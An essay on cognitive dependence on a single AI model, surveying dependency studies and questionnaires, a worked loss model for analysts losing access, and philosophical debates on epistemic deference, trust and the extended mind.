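# Cognitive dependence on a single AI system and the fragility it creates

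## What it means to depend on one AI system for thinking

A person or organisation is cognitively dependent on an AI system when they can no longer do their thinking work adequately without it. The system is usually a large language model (LLM), a program trained on vast amounts of text to answer questions, draft documents and work through problems in ordinary language. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are the best-known products of this kind. Most people who use an LLM rely on a company to run it, and that company can alter, restrict or withdraw it. The topic therefore covers how handing over reasoning affects people's abilities, and how changes to the model or its loss affect their work.

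Cognitive offloading is psychologists' term for using something outside the head, such as a shopping list or a calculator, to do part of a mental task. Suppose an analyst in a purchasing department writes short briefs on suppliers. Each morning she gives a supplier's accounts to a model and gets a draft back. She then asks the same model to look for mistakes in the draft, and asks it whether her firm should renew the contract. Ten years ago she would have relied on a spreadsheet, a colleague and a manager for this work. Now drafting, checking and deciding all depend on one system, and if the model misreads a footnote in the accounts when drafting, it may well misread it again when checking.

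Reliance on an AI system is regular use of it. It becomes dependence when suddenly losing the system would leave the user unable to function adequately. Some psychologists draw the distinction differently. *LLM-D12* (Yankouskaya, Babiker and colleagues, 2025) defines reliance as trust in a system to carry out tasks, and dependency as habitual or automatic use, often with less autonomy or critical effort. But a habit may be harmless. Many accountants use a calculator without thinking and could still do the sum on paper, and taking the calculator away would show which ones can.

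### The unavailability test

In *Who's in Charge?* (January 2026), Sharma, McCain and colleagues turned this idea into a rating scale and applied it to real conversations. Some of the researchers were from Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. The study is mainly about disempowerment, which the researchers define as a person's beliefs becoming inaccurate, or their value judgments and actions drifting from their own values. They treated "reliance and dependency" as one of four conditions that are not disempowering in themselves but might make disempowerment more likely.

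At the bottom of their scale, the AI is one tool among many and the user functions normally without it. In a mild case, the user habitually checks the AI or feels uncomfortable without it, but still functions normally. In a moderate case, the user has difficulty functioning without the AI and becomes distressed when it is unavailable. In a severe case, the user cannot function without it. A person could consult a model fifty times a day and still be at the bottom of this scale.

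The researchers studied 1.5 million consumer conversations held on Claude.ai between 12 and 19 December 2025. To protect privacy, they had models read the conversations. Claude Haiku 4.5 screened out those irrelevant to disempowerment, and Claude Opus 4.5 rated the rest. On a test set, more than 95% of Opus's ratings fell within one level of a human's. That is a fairly loose standard on a four-level scale, since "has difficulty" and "cannot" are only one level apart.

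In its summary of the study, Anthropic reported severe dependence in about one conversation in 2,500, moderate dependence in one in 450 to 500, and mild dependence in one in 150. The moderate and severe cases totaled 3,850 conversations, roughly one in 390. In these, Sharma and colleagues found people who worried about message limits, dismissed therapy or family as inadequate, or, in extreme cases, wanted guidance on whether to shower or eat first. About a quarter had no working human support left. Signs of potential disempowerment were more common when dependence was more severe.

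These are rates per conversation, from one provider, and they can't be converted into a share of users. One dependent person may account for dozens of the flagged conversations, and another may never type anything that reveals the dependence. More importantly, the screening step removed purely technical use, and software development alone made up about 40% of traffic. That step would very likely have excluded the purchasing analyst. Even if it hadn't, she would have had no particular reason to tell the model that she could not manage without it. The figures therefore describe people who depend on the AI in their daily lives and mention it, and they barely measure dependence at work.

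Sharma and colleagues also do not count most loss of skill as disempowerment. Their example is someone who can no longer navigate by the stars but has GPS. This seems right for their purpose, but it leaves open how that person would manage if the GPS failed.

### Questionnaires, and what they cannot show

The other way to find dependence is to ask people about it. The most widely tested instrument is LLM-D12, which Yankouskaya and colleagues developed in spring 2025. They gave 26 statements to British adults recruited online and kept the 12 that performed best in an analysis of 526 respondents. People rate each statement from 1 (strongly disagree) to 6 (strongly agree), with no neutral midpoint. They answer about their "primary" LLM, the one they use most, which makes the scale unusually well suited to measuring dependence on a single system.

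Six statements measure instrumental dependency, or over-reliance on the model for thinking and deciding, which is the kind the analyst has. Examples are "It is my go-to for assistance in decision-making" and "Making decisions without it feels somewhat uneasy". The other six measure relationship dependency, the tendency to treat the model as a companion, for example sharing private details with it or feeling less alone because of it. The two sets of answers correlate, but a statistical model with two separate factors fitted the data far better than one with a single factor.

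The average answers show a difference between reliance and dependence. Respondents scored the "go-to" statement at 3.9, close to "somewhat agree", and the statement about unease at 2.8, on the disagreeing side. Frequency of use, together with place, device and mode of input, explained only about 16% of the variation in instrumental scores. However, nearly everybody in the sample was a frequent user, and such a narrow range makes any correlation look smaller.

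Versions in other languages have mostly reproduced the two-factor structure. Coşkun Aslan, Uncular and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptation and Validation of the Turkish Version of the Large Language Model*, tested 387 regular users and recovered both factors after dropping one relational statement. They found no link between dependency and "need for cognition", a measure of how much people enjoy effortful thinking, and suggest that dependent users may be offloading strategically rather than avoiding thought. One null result is limited evidence for this, and the British data did show a weak negative correlation between need for cognition and the instrumental factor. *Developing and Validating the Spanish Version of the Large Language Models Dependency* (2026) also found two factors. Its instrumental statements worked consistently across languages, but some relational ones did not.

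A rival instrument, the LLM Dependence Scale that Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) present in *From assistance to reliance*, distinguishes functional from existential dependence. Dagnino, Fante and colleagues (2026), who reviewed 37 studies of problematic AI use in *Addicted, attached, or just delegating?*, find these labels misleading. They read the functional half as a measure of trust in the model's output, and the existential half as a measure of withdrawal, tolerance and impaired functioning. Elsewhere in addiction research, "functional dependence" means dependence that impairs functioning, but here impaired functioning falls under existential dependence. If this reading is right, someone with a high functional score may cope perfectly well without the model, and the existential half is closer to the unavailability test.

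The more serious problem is that neither questionnaire includes a task. The original pool for LLM-D12 contained statements about how well respondents would perform without the LLM, but Yankouskaya and colleagues dropped them because they performed poorly in the statistical analysis. The remaining statements largely measure confidence, habit and unease, so a nervous person who works well alone may score higher than a complacent person who is helpless without the model. A single survey also cannot show whether use produced the dependence or whether people who were already hesitant sought out the model. Nearly all the studies that Dagnino and colleagues reviewed were surveys, most of them taken at one point in time, and more than half drew on students.

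There is also some evidence that users are poor judges of how they would cope without LLMs. *Oops! ChatGPT is Temporarily Unavailable!* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes a study in which ten frequent users in South Korea gave up LLMs for four working days and kept a diary. They were chosen partly on their instrumental LLM-D12 scores, which can range from 6 to 36. These scores did not always rise with frequency of use. A content creator who used LLMs more than twenty times a day scored 16, while an English tutor who used them six to ten times a day scored 26. Without LLMs, participants often found that they had underestimated how long a task would take. They postponed some work, abandoned some, and accepted a lower standard than usual for the rest.

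Oh and colleagues argue that these gaps show how people had rearranged their work around the tool, and should not count as lost skill. Yet all ten participants reported that LLM use had impeded their learning or skills, and one developer admitted being unable to catch a bug. Both accounts could be true of different tasks. The diaries are not enough to decide between them, because nobody had measured the participants' abilities before they adopted the model.

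### Four quantities

The disagreement becomes tractable with four measurements of the same person on the same kind of work:

- A is output with the usual model.
- U is unaided output now.
- U0 is unaided output before the person adopted the model.
- S is output with the best available substitute, which may be another model, a manual procedure or a colleague.

All four need the same fixed standard of quality. Otherwise, people who accept worse work during an outage, as the diary participants did, will appear to have lost nothing.

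When the model goes, a sensible user falls back on whichever is better, working alone or using the substitute. The daily loss is therefore:

Loss = A − max(U, S)

The decline in the person's own ability is a separate quantity, U0 − U. Suppose three analysts, Rao, Lind and Moss, each produce ten acceptable briefs a day with the model, and each produced four a day before adopting it.

| | A | U0 | U | S | Daily loss | Weakened skill (U0 − U) |
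|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rao | 10 | 4 | 4 | 3 | 6 | 0 |
| Lind | 10 | 4 | 1 | 9 | 1 | 3 |
| Moss | 10 | 4 | 1 | 2 | 8 | 3 |

Rao's skill has not declined, but Rao still loses six briefs a day when the tool is unavailable. Lind has lost three quarters of an old ability but barely notices the outage because a second model is available. The two problems combine for Moss, who loses eight briefs. With the old skill intact, Moss would have lost 10 − 4 = 6, so weakened skill accounts for two of the eight. In general, the skill component of a day's loss is max(U0, S) − max(U, S), where U0 is a person's original output working alone, U is their current output working alone, and S is their output with a substitute. It equals the full U0 − U only when no substitute beats working alone. For Lind it is zero unless the second model also fails, which would reduce Lind's output to one brief a day.

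Suppose the job requires three briefs a day. Rao can deliver four without the model and so is not dependent on it under the earlier definition, despite losing more than half of the usual output. Moss can deliver only two, and is dependent. Lind does not depend on this model but does depend on having some model, a different kind of exposure that is easy to overlook while both services are running. Rao needs a backup, since practice that only preserves the old skill would not recover any of the lost briefs. Moss could meet the requirement again by regaining the old skill or arranging a better substitute.

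Two of the quantities are hard to estimate in practice. S is often better than people suppose. Participants in the diary study had avoided asking colleagues for help because it felt like an imposition, but when they lost access to the LLM and had to ask, a couple of them found the human help more useful. U0 is harder to estimate because hardly anyone records it in time, and for some users it is the wrong baseline. One undergraduate in the same study had never done a coding task without ChatGPT and said, "I don't think I can do it at all without it." Here U0 and U are both near zero, so U0 − U shows no lost skill, although the student might have learned to code by now without the model. People who learn a trade with AI from the start should instead be compared with similar people who learned it without AI. Dagnino and colleagues see converging evidence that over-reliance erodes skills, but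 measuring the size of U0 − U requires studies that test people on actual work.

### How a single model fails its user

So far we have treated the model as either present or absent, but it can fail in several ways, which affect different quantities. We distinguish the model (the trained system), the service (the product through which people reach it) and the provider (the company that runs it), because each can fail while the others are sound.

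A provider may make a silent update, changing a model's behaviour without renaming it or giving clear notice. The model is still available, so the analyst carries on as before. But A has changed, and may have fallen, and she will find out only if she happens to be measuring it.

Access may also stop. In November 2025, a fault at the network company Cloudflare disrupted ChatGPT and many other services. The suspension of Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 was a different kind of interruption. When access stops, the user has to rely on U and S as they are at that moment, with no time to improve either.

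Retirement is a provider's planned and permanent withdrawal of a model. A user who hears of it in advance has a chance to raise S before the date arrives. But putting work off until the model returns, as some of the diary participants did during their four days, does not help.

Finally, a model may be wrong in the same way for everyone who uses it. The service still works and its output looks normal, so users notice nothing until someone who doesn't rely on the model checks the output. Correlated errors also undermine the fallback of asking another person. If the purchasing analyst takes a brief she doubts to a colleague, and the colleague puts it to the same model, the colleague's approval doesn't give her an independent second opinion.

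## When it is reasonable to trust a source one cannot check

Taking a doubtful brief to a colleague only makes sense if it can be reasonable to rely on someone else's judgement. Philosophers call this epistemic dependence, which means believing something because a source says so, without having the source's reasons and often without being able to check them. Kant listed "think for oneself" among the basic rules for avoiding error, and many theories of knowledge treat dependence as second best. *Epistemic Dependence* (Hardwig, 1985) argues that this ideal of thinking for oneself is unrealistic and that people who followed it consistently would end up with worse beliefs.

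### Hardwig's case for deferring

Hardwig believed that smoking causes lung cancer and that relativity is correct, but had no evidence of his own for either. He could imagine gathering the evidence for any one of his beliefs, but not for all of them. He held that a person who has not investigated a claim still has good reason to believe it if they have good reason to think someone else has investigated it. Such reasons are odd because they concern the investigator and do nothing to establish the claim itself, so a chain of people relying on one another in this way must end with someone who has the evidence.

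In Hardwig's view this holds even if B could never carry out the investigation or understand its results. Otherwise, he argued, most beliefs in a complex society would be irrational, and its members would become less rational as the society learned more. His main example was a particle physics paper with 99 authors. The physicists spent about 50 person-years on the equipment and perhaps another 50 collecting data, and many of them would not have known how a given number in the paper was reached. Hardwig concluded that either a person can know something without having the evidence for it, or only the group knows it.

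He did allow a layperson to refuse to defer to an expert they suspect of being biased, lying or covering for colleagues. Such suspicions matter more to laypeople than to fellow experts, who can test the arguments for themselves. A layperson can also ask a third person whether the expert is any good, but then depends on that person as well.

To apply this to a model, we need reason to think it can stand in A's place, and philosophers disagree about whether it can. *Experts or Authorities?* (2024) denies that AI systems can have genuine expertise, however accurate their predictions. *The Turk Is Mechanical, and Yet He Plays*, a thesis on AI and testimony, points out that philosophers usually define testimony as requiring an intention to communicate, which present systems probably lack. Lange (2025), however, argues in *Epistemic Deference to AI* that some systems may count as authorities because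 they are reliably better placed than their users in a particular domain. The purchasing analyst doesn't need to settle this dispute, because even if her model is only an instrument, like a thermometer, she still needs reasons to expect correct readings from it.

### Goldman's tests, applied to a model

Hardwig thought that a patient who suspected a doctor of incompetence would generally need a doctor's knowledge to confirm it. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, was more hopeful that novices who lack an expert's reasons could still have grounds for trusting one expert over another. He listed five kinds of evidence: the experts' arguments, agreement from other experts, appraisals by third parties (including formal credentials), signs of interest or bias, and past track records.

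Novices can rarely judge an expert's arguments directly, but they can watch a debate and see who answers objections. Goldman also mentioned quick, smooth replies as a possible sign of mastery, but warned that well-coached witnesses give them too. This sign is almost worthless with a language model, because the model writes fluently whether or not it is right. The analyst can still check the parts of an argument that need no expertise, for example by looking up a footnote that the brief cites on page 40 of the accounts.

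Agreement is useful only if the sources are at least partly independent. Goldman imagined a guru whose followers believe whatever the guru believes. A thousand such followers add nothing to the guru's word, since they would agree just as readily if the guru were wrong. Coady, in *When experts disagree*, replies that this principle is not true in general and that Goldman's formal argument for it rests on an illegitimate assumption. But when the analyst asks the model to check its own draft, her situation is about as close to Goldman's example as possible.

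Human credentials are weaker evidence of an AI model's competence than they seem. Established doctors have judged the holder of a medical degree competent in the field's methods and basic facts, and a patient can reasonably expect that competence to extend to related questions. A model that passes the same examination may still fail at an easier, related task. Appraisals help more when they cover the exact task, as with the clinically validated medical imaging systems that Lange considers close to deserving deference.

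As an example of bias, Goldman cited a study of cancer drug research that found unfavourable conclusions in 38% of studies sponsored by nonprofit organisations and only 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. Lange suggests that AI systems may have fewer conflicts of interest than human experts because they operate without social or economic pressure. This is true at most of the model itself, because its provider has a commercial interest in how it behaves and often publishes the test results that customers use to judge it.

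Goldman thought track records might be a novice's best evidence. Someone who cannot predict eclipses can still go outside on the day and see whether the astronomer was right. Similarly, if the model predicts in March that a supplier will run out of cash by autumn, the analyst can check in autumn whether it was right. A long run of correct predictions is hard to explain by luck, especially when each question had many possible answers.

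However, her feedback is lopsided. If she drops a supplier on the model's advice, she may never learn whether the supplier would have delivered. She sees the bad suppliers the model recommended but few of the good ones it rejected.

### Should the model's answer replace one's own reasons?

Even if the model has a good record, the analyst must still decide what to do with her own view of a supplier. Linda Zagzebski defended the preemption thesis in her 2012 book *Epistemic Authority*. As *Epistemic Authority, Preemptive Reasons, and Understanding* (2015) summarises it, a person who learns what an authority believes should adopt that belief and let it replace all their own reasons on the matter. The person still has those reasons but no longer weighs them. Zagzebski compares this to stopping at a red light because the law requires it, without considering whether one is in a hurry.

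The main argument for preemption comes from the legal philosopher Joseph Raz and can be illustrated with numbers. Suppose the model judges 90 suppliers in 100 correctly and the analyst, working alone, judges 70 correctly. Suppose also that the questions are yes-or-no and their mistakes are unrelated. On average they will disagree about 34 suppliers, and the model will be right in 27 of these cases and the analyst in 7. If she overrules the model in a random half of their disagreements, she ends up with 80 correct judgements, compared with 90 if she always defers.

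Lackey (2018), in *Experts and Peer Disagreement*, objects that this argument doesn't establish preemption. The analyst would also get 90 if she kept her own reasons but gave the model's answer enough weight to always outweigh them. She can do better if she defers except when she knows the model is wrong. If she can prove it wrong in three of the seven cases where she is right and the model is wrong, she gets 93. But she can spot those three only if she still uses her own evidence.

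Lackey's deeper objection is that preemption leaves a person with no way to notice that an authority has gone wrong. Zagzebski discusses a physician who tells a patient to take 4,000 pills an hour. She argues that the patient may stop treating the physician as an authority, because the patient is more confident that nobody should take so many pills than that the physician is reliable. Lackey replies that the advice seems absurd only when the patient compares it with everything else they know, and under preemption they are not supposed to weigh that knowledge.

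Zagzebski (2017), in *Trust in Others and Self-Trust*, holds that the final test of any belief is whether it survives conscientious reflection on everything in one's mind, now and in the future. Under preemption, this test can still lead someone to reject an authority's claim, but only if the claim conflicts with something else in their mind. Lackey points out that beliefs pass this test more easily in an insular group, because the group also supplied most of the other beliefs. Hexsel partly defends a narrower preemption thesis, on which laypeople may rationally disagree with authorities only in a limited range of cases. Lackey's objection seems to me to succeed against the strict version, and the narrower one still requires people to recognise the exceptions.

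Lackey also describes what happens when someone who has relied on a single authority comes to reject it. They have not needed to collect evidence, hear opposing views or think the matter through, so they are left with very little. She calls the likely result "epistemic catastrophe". The same would be true if the authority became unavailable. The analyst might still read accounts as well as she ever did, but she would have to start every file from nothing because she has not formed her own picture of any supplier. Practice at reading accounts would not repair this loss, which is easy to mistake for skill decay.

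Lackey proposes instead that we treat experts as advisers, whose word is evidence to weigh along with other evidence. Advisers should also be able to explain their advice. In one of her examples, an oncologist who has not seen the test results tells a patient that he has pancreatic cancer, relying only on the word of a competent colleague. The oncologist may well know that the diagnosis is right, but cannot answer the patient's questions about it. Similarly, an analyst who passes on the model's recommendation cannot explain it when her manager asks for the reasons.

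Lange applies this debate to AI and comes down on Lackey's side. He thinks preemption is riskier with AI than with human experts, because a system may show no hesitation or self-doubt and users may assume that it has already considered whatever they know. On his account, users should defer to a system that has earned authority unless at least one of four conditions holds:

- the question lies outside the domain in which the system has been validated;
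- there is evidence of bias or recurring errors;
- a comparably reliable person or system disagrees;
- the user has relevant reasons that the system plausibly did not consider.

He concludes that few current systems will easily qualify for this kind of deference.

These safeguards are weak for somebody who uses one general-purpose model for everything. Supplier briefs may not fall within any validated domain. She will notice recurring errors only if she keeps records, and she won't learn that another source disagrees if she never consults one. If she has stopped reading the accounts, she will also have few reasons of her own. Lange expects his rule to protect expertise by keeping users engaged, but I doubt it would do much by itself, because on most days none of the four conditions will appear to hold and following the rule will mean deferring.

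### Trust without goodwill

The analyst may trust the model without weighing evidence, hardly thinking about its reliability at all. In *Trust as an Unquestioning Attitude*, Nguyen treats this as a form of trust in its own right. Most philosophers have followed Annette Baier in separating trust from mere reliance. If you set your watch by a neighbour's daily walk, you rely on the neighbour, but you have no right to feel betrayed if the neighbour stays at home. For Baier, trust also involves believing that the other person bears you goodwill. Karen Jones requires instead that they treat your dependence on them as a reason to do what you are counting on them to do, and Katherine Hawley requires that they have made a commitment.

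These accounts fit trust in people and organisations. Nguyen points out that we also talk of trusting ropes, the ground and our own memory, and of feeling betrayed when they fail. In Nguyen's account, we trust something when we rely on it and tend not to question whether it will do its job, brushing such questions aside when they arise. A novice climber who keeps worrying about the rope relies on it but does not yet trust it. An experienced climber trusts the rope and can concentrate on the climb. People have limited attention, so they could not function if they questioned everything they used.

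This account of trust describes how people use a model better than an account based on goodwill does. Someone who pastes a model's draft straight into a file has stopped asking whether the draft is right, but need not believe that the model cares about them. The account also explains why people can be slow to notice a change, since this kind of trust saves effort by removing checks. Nguyen warns that the basic workings of Google Search could change without its users knowing, and calls people "technologically gullible" when they build new tools into their thinking too readily.

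The older accounts are still useful because a provider can make commitments even if a model can't. A company may promise to give notice before it retires a model, and customers may reasonably feel let down if it breaks that promise. Nguyen presents the unquestioning attitude as one form of trust, alongside forms directed at people. A customer could trust the provider to keep its word and still check every brief.

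### Whose track record is it?

Nguyen separates trust in an object from trust in its maker. A climber deciding whether to use an old rope wants to know whether it is still sound after the wear it has had, and the manufacturer's good intentions don't show that. Similarly, the analyst's 200 good briefs are evidence about the system that produced them. If the provider changes that system but keeps the name, the analyst can't assume those briefs are evidence about the new one.

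The record still has some value. Goldman allowed trust to pass from proven experts to the people they train, because the trainees probably share their knowledge and methods. A new version of a model may likewise share much of its predecessor's training. The provider may also have its own record. If its last ten updates all improved the analyst's briefs, she has some reason to expect the same of the eleventh. But a provider's evidence is usually that a version is better on average across many tasks and customers, and such a version could still be worse at reading footnotes in supplier accounts.

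I think an old record supports trust in a changed system only to the extent that there is reason to believe the new version handles the task in the same way as the old one. Rebuilding the rest of that trust is slow, and if the system was updated without notice, the analyst won't know she needs to start. To be 95% confident that the new version makes mistakes in fewer than one brief in twenty, she would have to check 59 randomly chosen briefs and find no mistakes.

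A second source would help here. If two models had agreed about most suppliers for a year and suddenly began to disagree, she would have a reason to investigate, even without knowing which had changed. With only one model, she can still check its judgments against the accounts or the eventual outcomes. But the outcomes come late, and checking the accounts takes the effort she adopted the model to avoid.

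### Calculators, doctors and encyclopaedias

One reply is that people have long depended on single sources without much harm. Few people check their calculator against another one. Many see the same doctor for decades, and families used to own a single encyclopaedia. If this was reasonable, depending on one model seems no worse.

A calculator is safe to rely on largely because it stays the same. Its maker can't alter how it multiplies after selling it, so its accuracy last year is still evidence of its accuracy now. Its task is narrow and has a definite right answer, which anyone can check with pencil and paper. If it breaks, almost any other calculator can replace it, even for someone who has forgotten how to do long division.

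A doctor is much less predictable than a calculator, and doctors make serious mistakes. Doctors change too, but usually gradually. Most of a patient's protection comes from the system around the doctor. Other physicians trained and tested the doctor, and other physicians can examine the patient themselves and give a second opinion. The doctor can also answer questions and refer the patient to a specialist. Someone who relies on one doctor is therefore relying on a whole profession, much as Hardwig's physicists relied on one another.

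Every owner of an edition of a printed encyclopaedia has the same words, so when one reader finds an error, the discovery is useful to all the others. Wikipedia changes constantly, but it keeps a public history of its edits. A model typically composes a new answer for each user, so the analyst may well be the only person who has read the paragraph they are relying on.

These comparisons show that it can be reasonable to trust a source even when it is the only one. It matters more whether the source stays the same, whether its errors come to light, whether other people examine it and whether something else could replace it. A model can meet some of these conditions. A firm that runs its own fixed copy gains much of the calculator's constancy, though the answers are no easier to check. Trust also depends on the task. If the analyst asks the model to add up a column of figures, she is using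 it much like a calculator and can confirm the total in seconds. She has no such check when she asks whether to renew a three-year contract, and the provider may have changed the model several times before she learns whether the answer was right.

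## Whether the model is part of the user's mind

The debate about deference treats an authority as something outside the person who relies on it. Clark and Chalmers (1998), in *The extended mind*, argued that a mind can include objects outside the body when they do what memory or reasoning would otherwise do. If a language model can be part of the purchasing analyst's mind in this way, a provider that alters or withdraws it is interfering with her, and her loss differs in kind from the loss of a good reference book.

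### Otto's notebook

Inga hears about an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art, remembers that the museum is on 53rd Street, and walks there. Otto has Alzheimer's disease and writes whatever he learns in a notebook that he carries everywhere. He hears about the same exhibition, looks up the address in his notebook, and walks to 53rd Street. Most people would say that Inga believed the museum was on 53rd Street before she recalled it. Clark and Chalmers think Otto also believed it before he opened the notebook, because the entry guides his actions as the memory guides hers.

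Clark and Chalmers built up to their claim about beliefs with a weaker one about mental processes. Players of the computer game Tetris have to judge whether a falling shape will fit a gap. Rotating the shape in one's head takes about a second, but rotating it on the screen takes only about 0.3 seconds, including the time to select the button. Skilled players therefore use the button partly to find out whether the shape fits. Clark and Chalmers argue that if we would call a process thinking when it happens in the head, we should also call it thinking when it happens on the screen. Record and Miller point out in *Taking iPhone Seriously* that some philosophers accept this claim about processes but reject the one about beliefs.

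Clark and Chalmers also imagine Twin Otto, who is physically identical to Otto but once wrote "51st Street" in his notebook by mistake. Twin Otto walks to 51st Street, so the two men have different beliefs despite having identical bodies. Clark and Chalmers left open whether Otto would also believe an entry that somebody else had secretly added to his notebook. An unannounced update to a model raises much the same question.

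### Four conditions, and a model that somebody else runs

Clark and Chalmers listed four features that make Otto's case a clear one:

- The notebook is a constant in his life, and he rarely acts on a relevant matter without consulting it.
- He can get at the information without difficulty.
- He automatically endorses what he finds there.
- He consciously endorsed the information at some time in the past, which is why it is in the notebook.

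They thought the first three crucial and were unsure about the fourth, since people may perhaps acquire beliefs through subliminal perception or memory tampering.

Suppose the analyst's model runs on the provider's computers and has a memory feature, which carries details from one conversation into later ones. She can consult the model easily by typing a question. But Otto's entry exists before he looks for it, whereas the model composes its answer when she asks and may answer differently an hour later, so no stored sentence about the supplier could count as her belief. A memory entry recording that she prefers suppliers with two years of audited accounts is much more like a line in Otto's notebook. The trained model is therefore at most part of the process by which she thinks, and the memory file is the better candidate for holding beliefs.

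Constancy is harder to judge. The analyst consults the model on every file, and a short outage would not disqualify it. Otto showers without his notebook, and people temporarily lose some of their own capacities when they sleep or drink. But a provider can withdraw a hosted model for good, or change its behaviour and keep the name, so she can count on it through a working week but hardly through a three-year supply contract. Change alone doesn't rule the model out, because human memory changes too. In *Memento's Revenge*, Clark accepts that people reconstruct what they recall, and that their mood and later information affect the result. But Inga's memory changes through her own life, while the model changes when a company decides it should, for reasons that may have nothing to do with the analyst.

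Whether the model meets the third condition depends on who is using it. Clark and Chalmers expected the internet not to qualify unless the user was unusually reliant and trusting, and Clark later excluded Google on a phone for lack of automatic endorsement. Margondai, Rader and colleagues (2026), in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier*, argue that anyone who uses a language model well will check its output, so the model is "consulted, not extended". An analyst who pastes the model's drafts straight into the file, with the unquestioning attitude that Nguyen describes, meets the condition, while a colleague who looks up the footnotes does not.

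Chatbot memory mostly fails the condition of past endorsement. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Wu and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,050 memory entries from the ChatGPT histories of 80 regular users and found that ChatGPT had created 96% of them without an explicit request. The researchers identified requests by wording such as "remember" or "save", so they may have missed some. They also found that 84% of entries had a direct basis in what the user had said, and users can review and delete entries. Still, telling a chatbot that you dread a career decision is different from endorsing a lasting note that you fear failure, which is the kind of entry the researchers found.

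The trained model is even further from meeting the criterion of past endorsement, since no user has ever gone through its contents and approved them. Record and Miller make the same point about shared tools in general. *Memento's Revenge* leaves past endorsement off its list of criteria, which helps the model qualify, but then anything the provider builds into the system can become part of the analyst's mind as soon as she accepts it without thinking.

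### Coupled, embedded or scaffolded

Fred Adams and Kenneth Aizawa object that something can be coupled to a mind without being part of it. Wind and sail act on each other continuously, but the wind isn't part of the boat. Adams and Aizawa propose two marks that separate thinking from whatever assists it. The first is that thoughts have meaning of their own, while words on a page have meaning only by convention. The second is that thinking has a common set of underlying causes. Human memory, for example, follows regular patterns, such as better recall of the first and last items in a list, and they doubt that similar laws cover people using notebooks, photo albums and tattoos.

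Clark replies that neither a notebook nor a single neuron thinks on its own, and that his claim is about the notebook's role in a larger system. Against the first mark, he points out that people can reason by picturing overlapping circles, even though the overlap represents shared membership only by convention. Against the second, he suspects that processes inside the head differ from one another as much as they differ from processes outside it. These replies weaken both marks, but they do not show how close a connection has to be. Clark still needs his conditions to settle that, and a hosted model meets them only in part.

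A language model also does much of the reasoning, which a notebook cannot do. Clark and Chalmers allowed that another person, such as a secretary or an accountant, might hold some of one's beliefs. The analyst's model is more like the accountant than the notebook. When it compares a supplier's debts with the supplier's cash, it is most natural to say that the reasoning happened outside her mind and she accepted the result.

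Robert Rupert is the best-known defender of the alternative view that thinking is embedded, meaning that it happens inside the person but relies heavily on external aids. According to *From Wide Cognition to Mechanisms*, the two sides disagree about a single claim, that some of what we normally call the environment is literally part of the mind. Embedded theorists reject this claim and can still describe everything Otto does. Record and Miller report Preston's argument that the ordinary idea of a tool already explains his behaviour, and that revising the concept of belief would unsettle other concepts, such as disease, because we would have to ask whether the notebook had cured Otto's Alzheimer's.

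Clark and Chalmers reply that it adds a needless step to say Otto believes the address is in his notebook and then looks it up. Nobody explains Inga's walk to the museum by saying that she believed her memory held the address and then consulted it, and Otto uses his notebook just as automatically. The reply is fair for Otto, but people who use a model often do take the extra step. The analyst decides to ask, chooses her wording, and reads the output as somebody else's answer.

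*ChatGPT, extended* (Smart, Clowes and Clark, 2025) is mainly about whether a model can itself be extended, and its example is a chatbot that draws on a database of Clark's writings. It also considers a version of Inga who uses a notebook although she could remember the address, and concludes that her ability to remember makes no difference to whether the notebook is part of her mind. If so, a tool can be part of a person's mind even if the person doesn't depend on it. A model could be part of Rao's mind in this way, since he can still write four briefs a day alone.

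Smart and colleagues nevertheless concluded that their chatbot was not an extended system, because a separate program retrieved the passages and supplied them to it, whereas Otto opens his notebook himself. The analyst is similarly passive when a memory feature selects entries without her asking.

Kim Sterelny's objection applies most directly to hosted models. He points out that notebooks, maps and signs are in a shared space, where others can tamper with them or use them to deceive. Animals and people have therefore evolved to be somewhat cautious about what they perceive, while signals within one body come from parts that evolved to cooperate. Clark answers that people often drop this caution. Viewers of a film clip can miss large changes to a scene, which he takes as evidence that the brain uses the visible world as a stable external memory.

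Record and Miller think Clark underestimates how often people ought to check a tool's output. Their example is a driver following directions on a phone. Clark can allow for passive monitoring, such as noticing that something has gone wrong, but Record and Miller argue that responsible drivers often have to check the directions actively, especially when a mistake would be serious. A tool that needs such checks does not meet the condition of automatic trust, even when it is working well.

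Sterelny prefers to call such resources scaffolding, meaning supports that people build into their surroundings and develop their abilities around. He regards Otto as an extreme case of something much more common, though he does not think the extended mind thesis is false. One way supports differ is in how closely tool and user fit each other. *Extended view of the mind*, a set of reading notes on Sterelny's work, illustrates this with a stick made to its owner's preferred weight and length. The stick is individualised, because it fits its owner, and entrenched, because the owner has grown used to it and would be clumsy with another. Greenwood (2015) objects in *Is mind extended or scaffolded?* that some genuine cases of extension, including the use of unfamiliar tools, do not meet Sterelny's criteria.

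Scaffolding seems the most accurate description of the analyst's model. The term covers both how she has tailored the model to herself, such as through saved instructions, and how she has changed in response. It doesn't require that a system serving millions of people be part of each person's mind.

### What the user loses

The embedded view implies that the analyst loses a tool when the model becomes unavailable. The earlier formula, A − max(U, S), then measures the damage, and a substitute that matched her old output would repair it.

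If the model was scaffolding, an equally capable substitute may not be enough at first. She has learned which parts of the accounts to leave to the old model, how to phrase questions for it and which mistakes to look for. These habits may not suit the new model, so S starts low and rises with practice. She may also never have developed some skills because the support was always there. She needs time with both systems before she loses the old one, and training in whatever it had been doing for her.

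On the extended view, a user who loses access to the model has lost part of herself, and U measures her without that part. This makes weakened skill awkward to describe. Moss once wrote four briefs a day alone and can now write one. If the model is part of Moss's mind, Moss has lost no ability while the model is running, but loses a great deal when it stops. Whichever account of the mind is right, a manager who wanted to know in advance how Moss would cope without the model would have to measure U.

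In *The Ethics of Extended Cognition*, Carter and Palermos draw a legal and moral conclusion from the extended view. They start from the premise that intentionally harming a part of a person responsible for their mental faculties is personal assault. If a properly integrated external device can partly constitute those faculties, then intentionally damaging it is plausibly assault and more than property damage. They do not try to prove that devices can partly constitute mental faculties. Chalmers draws a similar moral in a passage quoted in Autonomy's *The ethics of extension*, where he says that stealing a smartphone would be closer to assault than to theft.

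Their test for integration is whether the person and the device interact continuously, each adjusting to the other. A list of phone numbers fails this test. They compare two people whose laptops a hacker has wrecked. One laptop was new, while the other's owner had spent two years arranging folders, shortcuts and settings to suit established working habits. They argue that only the second owner has suffered an assault.

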